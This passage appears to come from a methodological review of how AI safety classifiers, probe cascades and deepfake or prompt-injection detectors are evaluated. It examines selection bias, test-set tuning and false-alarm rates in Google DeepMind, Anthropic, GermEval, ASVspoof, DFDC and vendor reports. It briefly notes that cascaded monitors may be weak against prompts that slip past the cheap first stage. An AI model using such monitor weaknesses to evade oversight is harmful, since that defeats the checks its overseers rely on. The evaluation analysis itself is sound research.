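Luck may not explain all of the difference. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of development data might bring the chosen runs closer to the best ones. Some runs may handle programming requests better, which could not be detected with the development set because its ordinary prompts contain none. Testing the best runs on a third set of data would separate this advantage from luck, but an operator cannot benefit from the advantage without suitable development data.

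The team advises developers to put more effort into finding a good design than into trying many seeds. The gap between the best design and the simplest linear probe is over 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed (0.3 points) and about five times the average gain (0.8 points), so the advice holds with either figure.

Trying enough designs on the same development data can also bias the results. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. They scored the designs by their error on development data and on some very long prompts of a kind that the main experiments use only for evaluation. The error fell sharply early in the search, but they believe that much of this drop came from lucky seeds. Scoring each design on several seeds reduced the problem.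 On the test set, the error fell from 3.53% with the original attention probe to 2.53% with the AlphaEvolve design, a smaller improvement than the search had suggested. Even this improvement may be partly inflated, because it comes entirely from fewer misses on very long attacks, and the search had already used some very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues do not think that this contaminated the results significantly, since the AlphaEvolve design also did well with a different model and different data.

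The study's statistical comparisons cover only part of the uncertainty. The team estimated how often one design would beat another if both had 100 new training runs. The selected probe beat each of four older designs more than 99% of the time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. These estimates keep the test prompts fixed, so they leave out the error that comes from having a limited number of prompts. The language models' error bars reflect that error but involve no training runs. A fair comparison between a probe and a language model would need to include both sources of error for the probe.

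Kramár and colleagues also used these test comparisons to decide which probe to study further. This could bias the selected probe's result, but probably not by much, since three other probes had a lower test error. The team rejected one of those three because its results varied too much between runs.

### A probe that passes uncertain cases to a language model

The team combined its selected probe with a Gemini judge in a cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a higher one, and Gemini decides the rest. Because the probe's cost is negligible, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini costs about 8% as much as sending all of them.

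To find the best thresholds for every possible cost, the team starts by sending all prompts to Gemini and then moves them to the probe in the order that adds the least error for each call saved:

1. Sort the prompts by the probe's score.
2. Starting from the lowest scores, calculate how much the error changes as the probe clears more prompts itself.
3. Starting from the highest scores, calculate how much the error changes as the probe flags more prompts itself.
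4. At each step, extend the probe's range at whichever end adds less error per call saved.

The change in error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. Given the best policies for two costs, the system can reach any cost in between by randomly choosing between the policies for each prompt. Reaching the lowest error never requires this randomness.

The cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with the smaller Flash-Lite each had a lower test error than the same language model alone. Flash gave better results than Pro at every cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's longer reasoning. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. For the best combination of the probe and Flash, the study gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in some places and about 3% in another. Most of the confidence intervals overlap,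 and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the methods' apparent ranking.

The paper says the thresholds were set on development data, but also that the plotted results come from trying thresholds directly on the test data. It defends this by noting that only one parameter varies. This defence has some force, because neighbouring thresholds send almost the same prompts to Gemini, so trying thousands of them produces far less selection bias than trying thousands of independent detectors. A curve over all thresholds can also show a trade-off, as an ROC curve does, without any one point being presented as the system's performance.

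But the cascade has two thresholds. If the team fixed the relationship between the thresholds on the development data and varied only the cost on the test data, the description is accurate. If the team searched for the best pairs on the test data, it had much more freedom to fit that data. The charts also mark the point with the lowest test error for each language model. As with a minimum cost, an operator could reach this result only by knowing the test labels.

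The bias is harder to dismiss because the test error gives heavy weight to very long ordinary prompts. The selected probe flags ten of the 812 prompts of this kind. If a threshold happens to send three of those ten to Gemini and Gemini clears them, the test error falls by about 0.16 points. On new data, the same threshold might not send Gemini any wrongly flagged prompts.

The error bars do not include this effect. The team calculates them as if the cascade's error were the average of the two classifiers' errors, weighted by the share of prompts each one decides. That would be correct if the system chose at random which prompts to send to Flash. Sending a random 8% to Flash would give an error of 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. A cascade can do better than that only because it sends Flash the prompts the probe is likely to get wrong, and the calculation omits the uncertainty about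 which prompts those are. Fixing both thresholds on the development data and measuring the cascade once on the test data would have avoided the problem.

### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, combines two detectors in sequence. The first takes little compute and clears every prompt that scores below a threshold. A classifier as large as the main model then classifies the rest without using the first score, so the system flags a prompt only if both detectors flag it.

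Cunningham and colleagues trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 that the researchers had generated from a fixed set of questions and 2,500 that people had written while trying to defeat an earlier system. Many of the harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, so the researchers expect a much lower false positive rate on typical user traffic than on their test set.

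Their metric is a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates (FPRs) from 0.1% to 10% and weights the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10% equally. It is less noisy than recall at a single FPR. For the example detector whose scores follow two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, ordinary AUC is 0.92, but this version is only about 0.40. The restricted version is closer to what an operator needs than ordinary AUC, although half of its weight is still on FPRs above 1%. Like ordinary AUC, it does not account for the choice of threshold.

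The best two-stage systems cost less than a tenth as much to run as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss in performance. A system's cost is the first detector's cost plus the product of the second detector's cost and the share of harmless prompts passed on to it. If the first detector costs 0.1% as much as the second and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the system costs 5.1% as much as running the second on every prompt. Anthropic kept the real costs confidential, so the study's cost figures are only illustrative.

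Some of the two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The team attributes this to the two detectors making uncorrelated errors, which allows the first to remove many of the second's false alarms and few of its correct detections. The team varied the share of prompts passed on and measured each version on the test data, so selecting the best version slightly inflates its score, as in Google DeepMind's cascade. Since the reported gain is also small, the data do not establish that the combination is better than the large classifier.

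The study also shows that relying on development data can lead developers to choose the wrong design. One detector, made by retraining only the last layer of the main model, did about as well on the test set as a separate classifier that used roughly a quarter of the main model's computation. Yet its validation loss was much higher than that of fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. A developer who compared designs by validation loss alone would have rejected it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the detector handles unfamiliar prompts better because it builds on a larger model. Validation data that resemble the training data do not test this ability.

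The people who wrote the 2,500 test attacks did not know about these detectors, so the results don't show how well the detectors would perform against someone trying to defeat them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a two-stage system may be especially vulnerable, since a prompt that gets past the weak first detector never reaches the strong one.

### How *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines scores

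Anthropic's later system keeps the probe's score and averages it with the second classifier's. A high probe score can therefore still lead to a refusal when the second classifier is unsure.

To study such combinations, the *Constitutional Classifiers++* team compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a small classifier and an extra-small one about a third of its size. For each pair, the fused score is

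fused score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score

The team chose the weight α separately for each pair to minimise the share of successful attacks on the test set. This set has about 7,000 exchanges by people who contributed none of the training data, which reduces the chance that a detector recognises someone's style. But the team used the same exchanges to choose α and to measure the result, so the result is in principle too favourable.

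The bias is probably very small, because each pair has only one fitted weight and the test set is large. The team also published results for other weights, and equal weights were almost as good as the best ones for both pairs that include the probe. A developer could have chosen equal weights for those pairs without seeing any test data and reported nearly the same performance. Combining the probe with the small classifier did clearly better than using either alone, while combining the two separate classifiers helped only a little.

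The team attributes this difference to how strongly the detectors' scores correlate. On the attack exchanges, the small classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the extra-small classifier's, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. This comparison does not measure whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, which also affects how much fusion helps at a fixed FPR.

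For this comparison, the team set every detector and combination to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Even at this equal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Scientists would therefore see more false alarms from the probe than its WildChat rate suggests.

The production system weights the probe at 0.55 and the separate classifier at 0.45. The paper does not explain how the team chose these weights, but the exact values probably make little difference, since the results hardly change near equal weights.

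The computing savings look larger in the experiment than in production. By varying the probe's threshold on the test exchanges, the team found a cascade that beat the small classifier with one hundredth of the computation. The second classifier accounts for almost all of the cascade's computation, so this cascade would have to send only about 1% of exchanges to it. In production, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which implies about an 18-fold reduction in computation compared with running that classifier on everything. The paper also reports a 40-fold reduction for the production system, but this is relative to an older classifier that takes about three times as much computation to run.

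### False alarms on real traffic

The *Constitutional Classifiers++* study is unusual in reporting how often each system refused real user requests.

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade of such classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
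| Probe and classifier with combined scores | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which scored real traffic without blocking anything. The other systems' rates come from the first week after each launch. Blocked users may rephrase and try again, which can add refusals, so a shadow deployment could give a somewhat lower rate than live use.

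The paper emphasises a fall in refusals from 0.38% in an earlier study to 0.05%, but these figures measure different things. The earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), tested 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and found that the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.23% to 0.59%. A conversation can also contain several requests, which gives it more chances of a refusal than a single request.

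Anthropic's version of the earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused 0.050%, which is a reduction of about a third, not almost 90%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems protected different Claude models at different times. The final system also refused more traffic than the two systems between it and the original, although it uses far less computing than either. In these figures, its main gain over the two-stage cascade is that it uses an eighth of the computing.

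The production rates were lower than the public test data suggested. The team had set the first two systems, and the second stage of the cascade on its own, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite on ToxicChat, where thresholds set on simple instructions usually produced too many false alarms. WildChat consists of real conversations and may contain more unusual requests than Claude's traffic. The team could learn only from production data whether the rate would be higher or lower than on WildChat.

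A refusal rate differs from an FPR because it includes correctly refused attacks, but the two are almost equal when attacks are very rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and the system catches every attack, a refusal rate of 0.05% means that it refuses 50 requests in 100,000, of which 49 are harmless. Developers cannot estimate the miss rate from production traffic in the same way, because nobody has labelled the requests that the system let through.

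The cascade refuses few requests because its second stage, a separate classifier, clears nearly everything the probe sends it. Out of a million requests, the probe would send on about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would refuse all 55,000.

Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.23% of very long ones, far more than the 0.05% flagged by Anthropic's system. But Google DeepMind's test prompts were all programming requests, while Anthropic measured its rate on all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The probe detects cyberattacks, while Anthropic's system detects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which have less in common with everyday requests than cyberattacks have with programming. Comparing their false alarm rates fairly would require running both on the same traffic with the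 same definition of harm.

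## Competitions with hidden test sets

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the labels for their own test sets, and Anthropic's team used its test set to choose some fusion weights. Competition organisers can prevent entrants from tuning on the test set by withholding its labels. They publish labelled training data, let teams check their progress on a development set a limited number of times, and score the final entries on the hidden test set.

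Some organisers release the test items without labels and collect predictions, so a team could still label the items by hand. Others collect the teams' code and run it themselves, which keeps both the items and the labels secret.

Hidden labels stop a team from using the test set to choose its threshold, fusion weights or training run, but some selection bias remains. A team that enters six versions and reports the best is still selecting on test scores, and the winner is selected the same way from many teams. Ranking by minimum cost also scores every entry at the threshold that turned out to be best on the test set. If the test items come from the same source as the training data, a detector can still score well by learning features of that source.

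### GermEval 2026: harmful German tweets

The GermEval 2026 task used tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. Its four subtasks covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation. The metric was macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every class with equal weight.

In each subtask, one class makes up 87–97% of the training tweets, so a few tweets from the rare classes have a large effect on the score. The rarest of the six violence classes, glorification, has 27 of 16,431 training tweets. At the same rate, the hidden test set of 4,108 tweets would contain about seven, and they would determine a sixth of the score. If a detector found three of the seven and raised three false alarms, finding one more would add 1.8 points to macro-F1.

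*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the entry that won all four subtasks. It classifies each tweet by a majority vote of nine fine-tuned language models, in three groups of three. Models in a group share a base model, a training method and a set of training classes, and differ only in the folds they trained on. The team preferred groups that did well in cross-validation but had weak results on different folds from one another, hoping that the groups would rarely be wrong on the same tweets.

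The team scored combinations internally by giving each training tweet three votes, one per group, always from a model that had not trained on that tweet. The team entered six combinations per subtask in the competition.

| Subtask | Winning entry, internal | Winning entry, hidden test | Entry with the best internal score, internal | Same entry, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 87.54 | 89.56 | 87.54 | 89.56 |
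| Democratic order | 71.66 | 71.63 | 72.42 | 64.37 |
| Violence | 57.21 | 54.84 | 66.25 | 51.10 |
| Defamation | 82.13 | 83.02 | 82.13 | 83.02 |

(Two defamation entries tied at 83.02. The table shows the one with the higher internal score.)

The winning entries' internal and hidden scores differ by at most 2.4 points, but this gap may understate the inflation because each winning score is the best of six on the hidden test. If the team had entered only the combination it rated highest internally, its average over the four subtasks would have been 72.0 instead of 74.8. Not all of that difference is luck. On the democratic-order subtask, the combination with the highest internal score got 64.37 on the hidden test, while two combinations similar to each other got 71.63 and 71.36, so both are probably better than the first.

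Steigerwald and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between internal and hidden scores over all 24 results, and conclude that the internal score ranked the entries well. Most of this correlation arises because some subtasks are easier than others. Within each subtask, their results give correlations of −0.16 for calls to action, 0.26 for the democratic order, −0.61 for violence and 0.90 for defamation. These figures are rough because each subtask has only six entries, but the team also warns against trusting the internal ranking on violence.

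Much of the failure on violence probably came from choosing between combinations of models using too few rare tweets. The team could form up to 1,000 combinations of the type that scored highest internally, although an initial ranking reduced the number it had to consider. Some information may also have leaked between folds, because GPT-5.4 wrote extra training tweets for the rare classes after seeing randomly chosen real ones. If some of those real tweets were in the held-out fold, the models had trained on imitations of the tweets they then classified. The leak was probably a minor factor, at least for ordinary voters, because one entry trained half of its groups without synthetic tweets and its internal score was still 2.9 points too high, compared with 2.4 for the winner.

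**The gain over a single model** can be estimated only from cross-validation, because the team never entered a single model. The best single designs it lists had average macro-F1 scores of 86.6, 68.2, 54.3 and 81.5 over the five folds, in the order of the table. The winning combinations scored 0.9, 3.5, 2.9 and 0.6 points higher in cross-validation. These gains are approximate because the single-model figures average five separate scores while the combinations' figures pool all the tweets, and because the team chose the combinations partly for their high cross-validation scores.

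For violence, the team's first entry was the winning combination without its third group, which allows a fairer test of combining models. Adding that group raised the score by 5.7 points internally but by only 1.4 on the hidden test. Part of the internal gain comes from the voting rule, because with two groups each training tweet gets only two votes, and a tie goes to the majority class.

Steigerwald and colleagues call independent errors, rather than a stronger single model, the decisive factor, but their evidence is mixed. The nine voters disagreed most on the democratic-order subtask, where one group had trained without the majority class, which covers 87% of the training tweets. That group can never choose this class, so much of the disagreement results from how it was trained. On the same subtask, replacing two groups of smaller models with groups based on a 128-billion-parameter model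 raised the score on the hidden test set from 64.37 to 71.63. Model strength therefore seems to have mattered as well.

### ASVspoof 5: synthetic speech

The organisers of the ASVspoof 5 competition, Wang and colleagues, separated both speakers and attack types between the three sets.

| Set | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
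| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Test | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

The test set also includes recordings compressed in 11 ways, some of which use neural networks. The organisers removed test speakers who also appear in Librispeech, a public dataset used to pretrain many speech models.

Seven of the 16 test attacks modify or extend an attack from the development set, for instance by adding a filter designed to fool detectors, so the test attacks are less new than they appear in the table. All the genuine speech also comes from one collection of audiobook recordings, so the competition tests detectors on new speakers and attacks but not on a new source of speech.

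During the progress phase, teams could submit four times a day and see their results on part of the test set. In the final phase they had one submission, which the organisers scored on the whole test set. The final score was therefore based partly on recordings that teams had already used for feedback.

Development results were a poor guide to test results. In *Unmasking Deepfakes*, the detector version with the lowest equal error rate (EER) on development data had an EER of 0.34% there and 4.75% on test data. Another version had a higher development EER, 1.82%, but a lower test EER, 4.17%. Both sets come from the same audiobook collection, so the new attacks and compression in the test set probably caused most of the increase.

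In the closed condition, teams could use only the competition's own training data. The open condition allowed outside data and pretrained models.

| Entry | Condition | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T32, winner, fused | Closed | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24, third place, fused | Closed | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| T48, best entry marked as a single system | Closed | 0.581 | 0.935 |
| T45, winner, fused | Open | 0.075 | 1.000 |
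| T27, third place, fused | Open | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T31, best entry marked as a single system | Open | 0.150 | 0.224 |

The competition ranked teams by minimum cost, which does not measure calibration, so they had little reason to improve it. Ranking by actual cost would have made T24 and T27 the winners. At the fixed threshold, T45's poorly calibrated detector classified every recording as genuine.

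In the open condition, the best fused entry had about half the minimum cost of the best entry marked as a single system, and in the closed condition it had well under half. The gap overstates the effect of fusion alone, because the entries come from different teams, and teams that build several detectors may also build better ones. Some entries are not marked as fused or single, so a stronger single system could be among them. One fused entry in the closed condition did worse than a single baseline detector, with a minimum cost of 0.862 compared with 0.711.

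Outside data and pretrained models made a larger difference. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports minimum costs of 0.395 and 0.075 for one team's fused entries in the closed and open conditions, the same as T45's. The open entry still had a cost of 0.222 on the hardest attack, a pretrained version of the speech generator YourTTS, even though the development attacks include another version of YourTTS.

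In a later review of the results, Wang and colleagues confirm that performance drops under adversarial attacks and neural compression. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own detector, reports an EER of 0.14% on the same test data, compared with 2.59% for T45. The vendor measured this after the competition, without the limit of one submission that applied to T45, so it could have tested several versions and reported the best. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% on the ASVspoof 5 test data for a detector that had an EER of 0.03% on another benchmark, SpoofCeleb. The detector's error rate on individual ASVspoof 5 attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%.

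### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, ran the DeepFake Detection Challenge on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. More than 2,000 participants submitted over 35,000 models for detecting videos with swapped faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data. Teams trained on about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed their models' scores on 4,000 clips of other actors. For the final ranking, the organisers ran the models on 10,000 private clips. Half of these showed actors who appeared in neither earlier set, and half came from the internet.

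According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the top model on the public data had an accuracy of 82.56%, and the top model on the private data had 65.18%. These are different models, so the 17-point difference does not show how much any single detector's accuracy fell. The winner on the private data had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four models had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) reports the same two percentages as average precision, which measures ranking, so it is uncertain which metric they refer to.

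The competition ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. In their paper, Dolhansky and colleagues split the results by source.

| Model | All private clips | New actors | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
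| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All the clips were equally hidden, but the models did far worse on those from the internet. NTechLab's model was the best of the five on clips of new actors, but on internet clips it did worse than giving every clip the same prediction. The five models' ranking on the actor half was almost the reverse of their ranking on the internet half. This is partly a selection effect, because when models have nearly equal total scores, one that does better on one half must do worse on the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on the actor clips also tended to do well on the internet clips.

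The models could still rank internet clips to some extent, with an AUC of up to 0.734. Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes, so poor calibration on the new source contributed to the result. The winner's precision on internet clips was 98% at 10% recall and 54% at 90% recall. If half of those clips were fake, as in the whole private set, these figures imply false positive rates of 0.2% at 10% recall and 77% at 90% recall. The model could have helped an analyst find a few obvious fakes, but it would have flagged too many real clips to be usable by a platform that wanted to catch most fakes.

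*Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) points out that the top five results are so close that removing a few fake clips could have changed their order. Small differences between results in later papers on the same data call for similar caution. *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021) reports over 96% accuracy on 400 public clips, which its own team measured after the contest. It claims this would have topped the public leaderboard, but the leaderboard used 4,000 clips. Averaging the predictions of its three models gave a worse log loss (0.111) than the best single model (0.101).

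Scores dropped similarly on new data in later competitions. In *DFGC 2022* (2022), the leading detectors scored lower on two private test sets than on the public one, especially on the second. That competition had added videos from outside sources to its final evaluation. In the WildSpoof competition on fake speech, *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) reports notably worse results on the final test set than on an earlier one, and suggests that harder or unfamiliar conditions caused the drop.

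*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes stricter controls. The organisers released the test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the leading teams' code on a second, private test set and saw no major changes in ranking. This is good evidence that the leading teams had not tuned their models to the first test set. However, the ranking could stay stable even if all the detectors performed worse on images from a new source.

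### AILuminate: hidden prompts and an automated judge

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses safety classifiers to grade chatbots. It has two sets of prompts, which cover 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Developers can test their chatbots on the practice prompts, but the official test prompts stay hidden, which stops developers from training a chatbot to refuse those exact prompts. If the two sets are alike, a chatbot tuned to the practice prompts could still do better on the hidden ones than on real requests.

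Several language models, each fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers, together classify each answer as breaking the benchmark's rules or not. Human raters check a small share of the answers to verify the models' accuracy. The benchmark converts the results to a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

Hiding the prompts does not correct the judges' errors. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and the combined judges catch 90% of them but also flag 2% of harmless answers. The measured rate would be about 2.9%, almost three times the true one. For a chatbot that answers harmfully 20% of the time, the measured rate would be 19.6% with the same judges. False alarms therefore distort the measured rate most for the safest systems, which buyers are also most likely to compare. Human raters would need to check about 500 harmless answers to find ten false alarms. Ghosh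 and colleagues list both uncertainty in the automated judgements and the restriction to single prompts and answers as limitations of the benchmark.

### Reusing a test set and changing the source

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and co-authors compared public and private leaderboards in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little overfitting, although teams had checked their models against the public test data many times. This seems to conflict with the results of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which also ran on Kaggle.

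In a typical Kaggle competition, the public and private test items come from the same pool, so a gap between the two scores mainly reflects reuse of the public items. In the deepfake competition, half of the private clips came from a new source, so the gap may also reflect the change in data.

The deepfake results roughly separate the effect of repeated submissions from the effect of a new data source. The 2021 paper *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection* lists a log loss of 0.192 for the competition's winning model, apparently from the public leaderboard. The five winners scored 0.17 to 0.22 on private clips of new actors, so even after tens of thousands of submissions, the public score predicted performance on new clips from the same source fairly well. The same five models scored 0.66 to 0.70 on internet clips. The public and private scores are not exactly comparable, because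 the private clips also included visual effects that the public ones lacked.

The public test set was also large enough to limit the effect of reuse. If 35,000 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best result on 4,000 clips would be about 2.6 points too high. Real entries share many errors, which reduces this figure. A team could gain more by using the leaderboard's feedback to work out the labels, but ordinary trial and error cannot produce a gap of 17 points.

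The Kaggle finding is less reassuring when a score depends on a few rare items. The GermEval team reused its training tweets to compare many combinations. On the violence subtask, its internal scores rose by almost 15 points from the first entry to the last, while its score on the hidden test set fell by 2.3 points. The internal data for that subtask included more than 16,000 tweets, but only 530 were in the five violence classes, which together determine five sixths of the macro-F1.

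## What published benchmark reports disclose and omit

Few developers enter their safety classifiers in competitions with hidden labels. Most test them on public benchmarks and compare the results with rivals' published figures in their own reports. *GATE AI*, by Goehausen and Sousa, describes its methods in far more detail than most such reports. Their company sells Gate, the classifier being tested, so the report is better evidence of how developers present results than of how well Gate works.

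### One threshold for 16 benchmarks

Goehausen and Sousa criticise earlier reports for tuning the threshold separately on each benchmark and for not disclosing the operating point. They apply one threshold to all 16 of their benchmarks, so each result is what a customer with a single setting would get. This lowers some of Gate's scores. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails and other documents, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% at a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone. On ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing format, the figures are 74.6% and 83.6%.

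Goehausen and Sousa report 95% confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples for their main results and flag benchmarks with fewer than 200 items. They also list what they did not test, including attackers who adapt to the detector. They disclose that the product receives further training on internal data, so customers do not get exactly the model in the report.

Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for competing detectors and found F1 and recall most often and the false positive rate (FPR) least often. Without the FPR, a reader cannot tell whether high recall comes from a good detector or a low threshold. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a similar gap in a much smaller sample of six related defences. Three have a usable published FPR, two have none, and one has figures that belong to its attack-testing software.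 The three usable rates are hard to compare because each depends on a different setting, such as the threshold or the underlying model.

### Where the headline figures come from

Gate's headline F1 of 97.4% comes from five-fold cross-validation that assigns each prompt to a fold separately, so near copies of a prompt can end up in both the training and test data. Goehausen and Sousa also ran a version that keeps near copies in the same fold, but they do not report the difference between the two F1 scores, which would show how much near copies raise the result. They warn that the comparison is uninformative if the data contain no near copies, but do not state how many they found. Since they ran both versions, they could have used the stricter one for the headline score without extra work.

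Even under the stricter split, Gate is trained on most of each benchmark and tested on the rest. The report marks competitors' self-reported figures and treats them as upper bounds because the competitors may have trained on the same datasets, but by that standard Gate's own figures are upper bounds too. Goehausen and Sousa also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests, which would allow a fairer comparison with a detector that wasn't trained on the benchmark, but they based their rankings on the cross-validation results.

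The report also gives two accounts of how the headline threshold was chosen. In the first, it was the threshold with the highest F1 at an FPR of at most 1% on the cross-validation predictions, the same predictions that were then scored. In the second, it was chosen on separate validation data within each training fold. The first account is more likely, because the procedure described for the separate data has no limit on FPR and gives a threshold of 0.5, which belongs to the report's other set of results, with an FPR of 4.2%.

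This has almost no effect on F1, because a single threshold chosen on 12,111 items can overfit only slightly, but it matters more for the FPR. The published figures imply that about 3,260 of the items are harmless and that Gate flagged about 33 of them. If the threshold search used these items, the threshold was chosen to reach the 1.0% FPR, so that figure is not an independent measurement. With 33 false alarms, the true rate for similar prompts could be from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

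The thresholds from the separate validation data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 over the five folds, although Goehausen and Sousa describe them as tightly clustered. The F1 scores barely changed, staying between 98.5% and 98.7%. When F1 varies this little, it is not much help in choosing a threshold, even though the FPR may differ a great deal between 0.20 and 0.65.

### Comparisons at a matched false positive rate

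To compare detectors fairly, Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold so that its FPR on a benchmark matches a competitor's published FPR, then compare the two detectors' F1 or recall. For example, on a prompt injection benchmark from the company deepset, the detector Vigil has an F1 of 61.5% at an FPR of 1.2%, while Gate has an F1 of 91.7% at the same FPR.

The method is sound if the developer sets the matching threshold on separate data. Goehausen and Sousa set it on the same items they score. They call this "double-dipping" and acknowledge that it slightly overstates Gate's F1. Liu also sets thresholds for an FPR of 1% on the harmless items used for scoring and says that this favours the detectors, but does so for all 15, so none gains an advantage over the others. In the Gate comparison, only Gate's threshold is fitted to the test items, while the competitors' scores come from earlier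 publications.

The advantage can be larger on a small benchmark. On BIPIA, which contributes only 125 items, Gate's F1 is 80.2%, 7.8 points below that of the best competitor, JavelinGuard. In the matched comparison, at an FPR of 0.0%, Gate is 3.9 points ahead. Gate probably already raised no false alarms on BIPIA at the common threshold, so a lower threshold could catch more attacks and still raise none. If so, recall rose from about 67% to 85%. A customer could get this improvement only by knowing in advance how far to lower the threshold for material like BIPIA.

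Goehausen and Sousa also select which matched comparisons to show. For each benchmark, they go through the competitors from best to worst and show a matched result for the first one that has a published FPR and for which matching raises Gate's score. If no competitor meets both conditions, they show no matched result. The table therefore omits cases where matching hurts Gate. Outsiders can spot this problem only because the table's notes explain the rule.

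The rule does not apply to the column for Lakera Guard, a commercial rival to Gate. Goehausen and Sousa write that Gate equals or beats Lakera Guard in every true comparison at a matched false positive rate, but the column has such comparisons for only two of its seven benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Basis of the comparison | Gate's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | Lakera's published FPR, 0.7% | 6.4 |
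| ILION-Bench | Lakera's published FPR, 29.5% | 3.0 |
| Three GenTel sets | Gate at 1% FPR, Lakera's FPR unknown | 3.3 to 30.2 |
| Two sets of harmless prompts | Each detector at its own threshold | 9.7 and 16.0 |

The largest lead comes from a benchmark where Lakera Guard's operating point is unknown. On the two sets of harmless prompts, the comparison shows only that Lakera Guard raises more false alarms, possibly because its threshold is lower.

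Another set of intervals is too narrow. Some competitors were tested on fewer items than Gate, so Goehausen and Sousa draw samples of the smaller size from Gate's predictions to see how much its F1 varies. For ILION-Bench, they draw 380 of the 400 items, which gives an interval of 0.837 to 0.854. This interval reflects only the effect of leaving out 20 items at random each time. An interval for 380 new items would be about four times as wide, roughly 0.81 to 0.88. Lakera Guard's F1 of 0.809 is well outside the published interval but at the edge of the wider one.

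### A leakage check that every detector passes

Goehausen and Sousa tested whether information about the test labels had leaked into training by shuffling the labels after Gate had made its predictions, then rescoring those predictions. The AUC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and they concluded that no such leakage had occurred.

But every detector passes this check, even one that had memorized all the test labels during training. Its AUC would be 1 on the true labels and about 0.5 on the shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between predictions and labels regardless of how that link arose.

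A useful version of the check is to shuffle the labels before training and then repeat the whole procedure. The detector should then do no better than chance on held-out items, because random labels give it nothing to learn. If it does better, some step has used the test labels, for instance by selecting input features on all the data before splitting it. Goehausen and Sousa mention that their software can run this version, but they do not report a result.

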